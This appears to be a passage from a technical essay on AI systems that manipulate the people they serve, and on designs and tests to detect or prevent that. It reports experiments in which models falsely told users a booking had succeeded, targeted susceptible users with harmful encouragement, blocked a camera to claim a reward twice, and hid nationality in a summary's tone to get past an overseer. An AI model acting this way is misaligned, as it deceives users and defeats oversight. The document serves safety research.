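The designer must still identify every delicate part of the state and be able to observe it at least partly, which is difficult for something like a belief. Farquhar and colleagues also note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that the objective depends on, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A delicate part that the designer misses is open to manipulation, just as a missed agent is. The protected state must also be stable.

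### Freezing a model of the person

Designers can also score the system against a fixed model of the person, as Everitt and colleagues proposed for a recommender. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if shown on its own. The predictions then exclude the effects of earlier posts, but still include the effect of a heated post on the person looking at it.

Even an accurate frozen model can hold people to preferences they would have outgrown. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers freeze its model of a user, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

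Using people's current preferences instead restores the incentive to change them. In another of their examples, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that uses his original ratings never shows him conspiracy theories. But if developers had fixed the model when Bob was already a believer, the system would show him them every time.

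Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems that serve people whose preferences change. Each objective either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the system's best option in many settings is to do nothing. The researchers also note that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. The designer therefore has to choose which version of the person counts, and the causal graph can't determine that choice.

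### Restricting the system to prediction

A system that only answers questions has fewer ways to affect people, but its answers can still influence whoever reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate this with predictions of company profits. Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. If investors and customers do see one, it earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the system predicted. A system rewarded for accuracy does best with a prediction x that makes itself true:

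x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5.

The prediction is perfectly accurate only because people read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a system free to choose how it phrases an answer has more ways to produce self-fulfilling prophecies. When people ask about future risks, however, they usually want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

Designers can limit the danger by letting the system choose only from a short list of answers they consider safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a low-bandwidth oracle. It must care only about its reward for the current question, or it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. The same problem arises if designers split a question with 1,024 possible answers between two systems that supply five bits each, unless the designers can score and finish with one system before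 starting the other. They must also avoid questions where giving an answer makes it true. These precautions don't require agent labels, but designers have to anticipate how readers will respond.

#### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when no one reads its answer, so a reader's response can't affect the reward.

1. The oracle produces an answer.
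2. With a small probability, an erasure occurs. An automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and people then read its answer.

If F is the quantity to predict, o the answer, and I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

R = −I × (F − o)².

The oracle maximises this by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. For the company above, that is 6. People who read the prediction raise the actual profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, which makes the answer wrong, but the oracle had no incentive to cause this. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 such companies. Its error fell to zero only when nobody saw the predictions.

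*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle design as two copies of the world. It shows that the oracle's answer affects the actual world, but its reward comes only from the copy where nobody reads the answer. It therefore doesn't matter which nodes in the actual world are agents.

The designers instead have to make sure that no person or other AI system reads an erased answer, even in the logs. The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate, and the question must be one it can score. If people want to know whether a treatment works, for example, someone must test the treatment after an erasure. No one may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

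*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures occur only in the planning model. This avoids discarding real answers, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the model represents what happens to an answer. If the model omits a route by which people see the answer, the system can plan to influence them through that route.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

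*MONA* replaces any reward for what happens after a step with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. In the budget example, an overseer other than the manager could judge each report before the manager reads it, so the manager's later approval would add nothing to the reward for writing the report. But if the manager were also the overseer, slanting the report could still raise the reward within a single step.

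Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate them and no single step can do unacceptable harm. They must also keep the approval independent of real outcomes. One of MONA's experiments shows why. A language model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each applicant using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. MONA prevented the system from encoding nationality in the summary when approval came from a language model that rated the summary. But when approval depended on a frozen model's decision based on the summary, the system learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it.

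A labeller using the adaptation test would probably not label that frozen model an agent. An LCDT system could then exploit it in the same way, so avoiding agent labels does not solve the underlying problem.

The method also sacrifices useful strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognise. MONA's developers give the example of an AlphaGo move that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have difficulty learning such a move. In 2025, the developers advised against using the method for the systems of the time because they considered the risks it addresses still limited.

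*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later examined what happens when a learned model replaces a reliable overseer. It used one of MONA's simulated environments, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when a box goes in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice.

| Training method | Runs that exploit the camera | Runs with the intended behaviour |
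|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that MONA's developers released, and the last comes from Heath's pilot. The learned approval model combined one classifier that predicted the intended behaviour with another that predicted exploitation. The agent trained with it showed no exploitation, but it also seldom did the task. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that does very little has few chances to exploit anything, so the lack of exploitation may reflect weak training rather than a good approval model. Longer training could improve the agent's performance or bring the exploitation back.

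## Testing a labelled system for remaining manipulation

A modeller who has traced every path and labelled doubtful nodes as agents may still have missed an agent. Four checks test the system's behaviour for the effects of such a mistake.

| Check | What the tester does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Adds or removes one agent label and lets the system plan again | The chosen action changes when a person gains a label |
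| Planted person | Adds a simulated person with a known weakness | The system exploits the weakness |
| Changed response | Changes how a person reacts to the system's actions | The system changes how it treats that person |
| Default comparison | Compares people's decisions under the system with their decisions under a default policy | Decisions shift towards the system's goal |

Flipping a label requires access to the labels, and changing a person's response usually requires simulating the person, since testers can't control how real people react. The other two checks work even when nobody can inspect the system's causal model.

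### Flipping labels

In the budget example, removing the manager's label changes the system's choice from a plain report to a slanted one. This shows that the label matters, but adding labels is the better way to find missed agents. When two managers each control half the budget and read the same report, the system slants the report if only one of them is labelled. If the tester labels the other one too, the plain report is worth 6.5 and the slanted one 5.5, so the system reports plainly. This change shows that the system had been slanting the report to influence the second manager.

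Labelling the test suite also switches the system from running the tests to skipping them. The check identifies nodes that the system gains by influencing, but it doesn't distinguish people from tools, so somebody still has to do that.

Flipping one label at a time can miss agents who matter only together. Suppose three missed managers each hold 15% of the value, and the system gains from slanting when missed agents hold more than 20%. Labelling any one of the three leaves 30%, so the system goes on slanting. A tester can detect them by recording how far the best action leads the alternative after each flip. With all three missed, slanting leads by 5 × 0.45 − 1 = 1.25. Each added label reduces the lead by 0.75, so two labels would eliminate it. Recording the lead takes 50 runs for 50 nodes, whereas flipping every pair would take 1,225. The reductions add up only if each person's decision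 contributes separately to the outcome, which is not the case when a budget needs two signatures.

In the ice cream simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, adding or removing the delicate mark on the person's position is equivalent to flipping a label. Pushing the person gives no reward by itself, and taking the short path has no effect while the person is in the way. With the mark, the agent plans as if the person stays on the path whatever it does, so pushing and then taking the short path scores 0, compared with 1 for the long path. Without the mark, the agent's plan includes the push moving the person, so the short path scores 10 and the agent pushes. The agent also pushes if the designer marks the person's mood instead of their position, because the reward depends on where the person is standing.

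#### Experiments that cut or keep a link

No published experiment appears to have varied agent labels directly by mislabelling some of a model's nodes and measuring the damage. In the closest work, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents in two small games with the link to the other player's decision either cut or left in place.

In one game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller earns 2 for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so the ordinary agent always defends and hides its weakness. When the link is cut, the agent's choice appears to it to have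 no effect on the opponent, so it retreats when weak. This honesty lowers its average utility only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the other game, the signaller earns a reward only if the other player acts on its message. Cutting the link therefore leaves the signaller with nothing to learn, which is a known drawback of a correct label.

Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which rejects any candidate policy that meets a formal definition of deception. This produced the best honest policy in both games. But someone has to specify who the other player is and how that player behaves, so shielding would not protect a missed agent. It also checks every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

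These experiments compare a correctly labelled opponent with an unlabelled one. Neither game includes a second person who was left unlabelled, or an object mislabelled as an agent. The figures for partial labels, false labels and thresholds in the budget example were calculated from the rule, and no experiment has yet confirmed them in a trained system.

### Planting a susceptible person

A tester can check the labelling process and the rule together by adding a person to the environment and letting the usual process decide the label. If the tester applied the label by hand, the test would show only whether the rule cuts the link. Withholding the label by hand would guarantee the system an opportunity to manipulate, so the test would show only whether the system takes it.

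In the budget example, the tester could plant a manager with a separate budget who approves every slanted report and refuses every plain one. If the process misses this manager, slanting is worth 9 and reporting plainly is worth 0. With a difference this large, a minor drawback to slanting is unlikely to hide the problem.

One planted person is seldom enough. If the process has an independent 2% chance of missing each person, the tester needs 149 planted people for a 95% chance that it misses at least one. If the chance is 0.1%, the tester needs almost 3,000. The planted people should also reach the system by different routes, because a test with a hundred managers who all read its reports would not show whether the process misses a clerk behind a web form.

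#### Language models trained on user feedback

The experiments closest to this check used language models. Williams and colleagues showed that a model could learn to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. They also gave a trained model two user descriptions that differed only in the user's character traits. The model encouraged the susceptible user's harmful behaviour and gave the other user appropriate advice. A tester can copy this design, because any difference between the two replies must come from the traits or from chance.

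Their other settings show how the exploit can change when developers try to block it. In one, the model tries to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. When trained on user approval, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. A test that checked only for false confirmations would have missed this.

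General safety benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended this work to 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. A separate language model rated how harmful each reply was from 1 to 10, and the researchers measured

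gap = average harm to susceptible users − average harm to other users.

This measure works well for a planted-person test because it separates targeting from behaviour that is equally bad for everyone. Three people also rated 150 replies, and their ratings agreed with the language model's about as closely as with one another's.

| Setting | Correlation between model size and the largest gap |
|---|---|
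| Chatbot presented as a therapist | −0.84 |
| General chatbot advising on a harmful action | +0.81 |
| General chatbot answering political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted susceptible users less in the therapy setting and more in the other two. Presenting the advice chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and targeting. To reproduce the strong negative correlation, the researchers also had to state the users' vulnerability openly and remove hints of it from their writing style. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at exploiting subtle cues. A test with a planted person in one role therefore gives little evidence of how the same system would behave in another.

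Testing before training doesn't predict the result either. Three of the models began with a gap of zero, and one of them, a 4-billion-parameter model, ended with a larger gap than two smaller models from the same family. If a system keeps learning, the tester has to repeat the check.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience of 20 simulated people would prefer. They measured five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about products, after each of two training methods. Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

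The changes vary widely in size. The largest was a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, from 1.66% of one model's posts to 4.79%. With the same training, the other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou also tested one trained model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So training on simulated buyers made the model more persuasive to human ones, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

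Developers already train on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will react to a reply with "Love". Across ten past updates to a chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rates among live users. But its developers warn that using this signal alone would give too much weight to a positive tone, and they combine it with checks on factual accuracy and safety.

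All these experiments test optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes a model towards whatever earns approval. None of the models planned with an influence-severing rule, and none of the experiments added or removed agent labels for users. The results support the assumption that a trained system will find an exploitable person if it can influence one, but they don't show how often a labelling process would leave someone open to that influence.

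#### How far simulated people resemble real ones

How informative a planted person is depends on how well it is simulated. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with human ones and found that they differ in sycophancy, which matters here. The models were more sycophantic than the human users they talked to, but less sycophantic than the simulated ones. The simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response and became more so, while human users changed only a little.

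Small choices in the simulation can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling simulated users to use words such as "please" and "sorry" sparingly moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category and reduced the tested agent's success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%.

A simulated person may be too easily pleased and reward an exploit that would fail on a human, and may also lack weaknesses that humans have. If the system exploits a planted person, the tester learns that it has an open route to people. A failure to exploit that person doesn't rule out such a route, because the tester may have planted the wrong weakness.

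### Changing how a person responds

A system trying to influence someone has to adapt when that person's reactions change. Suppose the manager has become suspicious of glowing reports and now approves them with probability 0.3, down from 0.9, but still approves plain reports with probability 0.4.

| Manager | Approval after a slanted report | Value of plain report | Value of slanted report | System writes |
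|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 0.9 | 4 | 8 | Slanted |
| Missed | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | Plain |
| Labelled | 0.9 | 6.5 | 5.5 | Plain |
| Labelled | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Plain |

If the manager is missed, the system switches from a slanted report to a plain one, which shows that it was slanting the report to influence the manager's response. If the manager is labelled, it reports plainly both times. This applies Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test to the system instead of the node. The tester doesn't need to know whether the manager has a label, or even whether the model contains a node for the manager.

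The system must have a chance to learn about the change. For many trained systems, such as a recommender with a learned user model, this means retraining.

#### Choosing the change

The change has to be large enough to alter the system's best action. Slanting is the better action whenever the manager approves slanted reports with a probability above 0.5. If the tester lowered that probability only to 0.6, slanting would still be worth 5 and reporting plainly 4, so the system would slant both before and after the change and pass the test. A system that reports plainly because the manager is hard to persuade would also pass if the tester made the manager even harder to persuade. The tester should therefore try changes in both directions.

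Changing one person at a time shows whom the system is trying to influence. In the earlier example, two managers share the budget and only one is labelled. If the unlabelled manager becomes suspicious, the plain report is worth 5.25 and the slanted one 3.75, so the system switches to the plain report. If the labelled manager becomes suspicious instead, the plain report is worth 3.75 and the slanted one 5.25, so the system keeps slanting.

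A correctly labelled system can also change its behaviour for a harmless reason. In the earlier example with a 50/50 prior, the system reserves a machine because it predicts approval with probability 0.65, above the 0.6 needed to make the reservation worthwhile. After the manager becomes suspicious, it predicts 0.35 and makes no reservation. It still reports plainly, and its behaviour changes only because it has a better forecast of the manager, whom it isn't trying to influence.

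A tester who knows the prior can avoid this false alarm by swapping the two approval rates, so that the manager approves 90% of plain reports and 40% of slanted ones. The average is still 0.65, so every score in the labelled system's plan stays the same and its behaviour should not change. If the manager is misclassified as a non-agent, the plain report becomes worth 9 and the slanted one 3, and the system switches to the plain report. With a different prior, the tester has to choose new rates that keep the average the same under that prior.

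#### Separating a missing incentive from a lack of skill

A system may also pass a test because it isn't capable enough to find the manipulation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) addresses this with "unit tests", environments so simple that any learner that responds to the forbidden incentive should be able to pursue it.

In one of them, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs it 0.5 now and raises its reward in the next round by 1. The designers want a short-sighted agent that considers only the present round, so it should always defect. An agent that usually cooperates has responded to an incentive that its designers meant to hide from it.

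Ordinary short-sighted learners mostly passed. The researchers also tried population-based training, which trains many copies at once and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often failed, although the reward was the same and each copy was still short-sighted. In three of the five runs shown, a short-sighted version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

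If developers build several LCDT systems with different labels and keep the one that earns the most, they would likewise favour one that doesn't label the manager as an agent, even though no version plans to corrupt its labels. Testers should therefore repeat the checks on the version developers keep, and again whenever developers change how they train or select it.

### Comparing effects with a default policy

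The most direct check is to measure the system's effect on people. In the budget example, the natural default is to send every manager a plain report, after which 40% approve. If the system's own reports lead 90% to approve, it has raised approval by 50 percentage points. The tester can measure this without knowing the labels.

The comparison with the default can also detect harm that the system has no incentive to cause. If a slanted report is quicker to write, an LCDT system may slant it even though the manager is labelled as an agent. It still does so when the tester flips the label or makes the manager suspicious, so only this comparison shows that the manager is being misled.

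The ice cream agent's accidental pushes are another case. Farquhar and colleagues also scored that agent with a penalty of 11 for each push, which the agent never saw. Its average score fell from 1.43 to 0.9, which implies that it pushed the person in about 5% of runs. Flipping labels would have shown that the mark on the person's position was working.

However, averages can hide targeted manipulation. A tester needs about a dozen managers in each group to detect a rise in approval from 40% to 90%. But if the system manipulates only 2% of managers, average approval rises from 40% to 41%, and the tester would need about 38,000 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If the tester can identify groups that might be susceptible, comparing those is far more efficient.

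#### The recommender simulation

Choosing the default is harder when people would change anyway. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender in which every user becomes more interested in whatever topic the system shows them. Users who like what they see also return more often, and others gradually leave. The recommender's score depends on how well it predicts clicks, so it can improve either by learning what users like or by making users more predictable.

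Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate faster than those without it. They also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and changed interests more overall. But this extra influence appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training, so testing an early, weak version would have given false reassurance.

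Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective in this simulation in 2022, using 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 100 random seeds. Marking users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without affecting loyalty. Freezing the protected preferences, applying a simple rule for how they develop, and simulating them under random recommendations all gave similar results, though the last did slightly better.

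Even random recommendations cause some drift, so every recommender would have failed a test that used unchanged preferences as the default. Using random recommendations as the default shows how much drift the system adds. But some of the added drift comes from accuracy alone, because an accurate recommender shows each user the same topic more often. Farquhar and colleagues did not rate the resulting preferences as better or worse, because they did not know what desirable behaviour would look like for users' preferences.

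The simulation also shows why a remedy that passes a small test may fail in a larger one. Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence. This largely solved the problem in their unit tests but not in the recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues reran the recommender simulation with rotation, preferences drifted more slowly at first but further in the end. The rotation had slowed learning early on, then made the recommender more accurate.

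#### Measurements on real people

The largest of these comparisons with human participants is in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026). They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and asked for their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side and, in half of the conversations, to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus payment.

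On public policy, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to do so and in 8.8% otherwise. Counting manipulative phrases would have made the instructed version look more than three times as bad, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs. Both changed beliefs more than the cards did. In the investment task, by contrast, the instructed version strengthened more people's existing beliefs than the uninstructed version did. In the supplement task, the uninstructed version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

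The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what the model added to ordinary advocacy. A neutral baseline would probably have shown a larger effect. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, so a tester can't assume that results from one population apply to another.

Akbulut and colleagues prompted their model to persuade people but did not train it on people's reactions, so their experiment helps show how to measure manipulation but doesn't test what a system would learn to do. A smaller study, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), showed 120 people manipulative and neutral replies to measure how much the manipulative ones changed their judgement, trust and compliance.

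Both manipulation and good evidence can change a person's decision, so a changed decision alone does not show manipulation. When the right answer is known, a tester can compare how often people approve answers with how often those answers are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) uses this design to study models trained on human feedback. The researchers asked human evaluators to judge the original and trained models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. They tested whether approval rose faster than correctness and whether evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. To make the comparison fair, they measured acceptance of wrong answers only on problems that both models had got wrong.

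When nobody knows the right answer at the time, people may be able to judge the system's influence later. *RLHS* (2025) gave evaluators simulated future outcomes before asking them to rate an AI consultant's advice. Training on these ratings served users' interests better than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction remained high. To test the budget system in a similar way, a tester could ask managers to rate each report when they read it and again after the project has succeeded or failed. If slanted reports get high ratings at first and low ones later, the managers would probably not endorse how the system influenced them.
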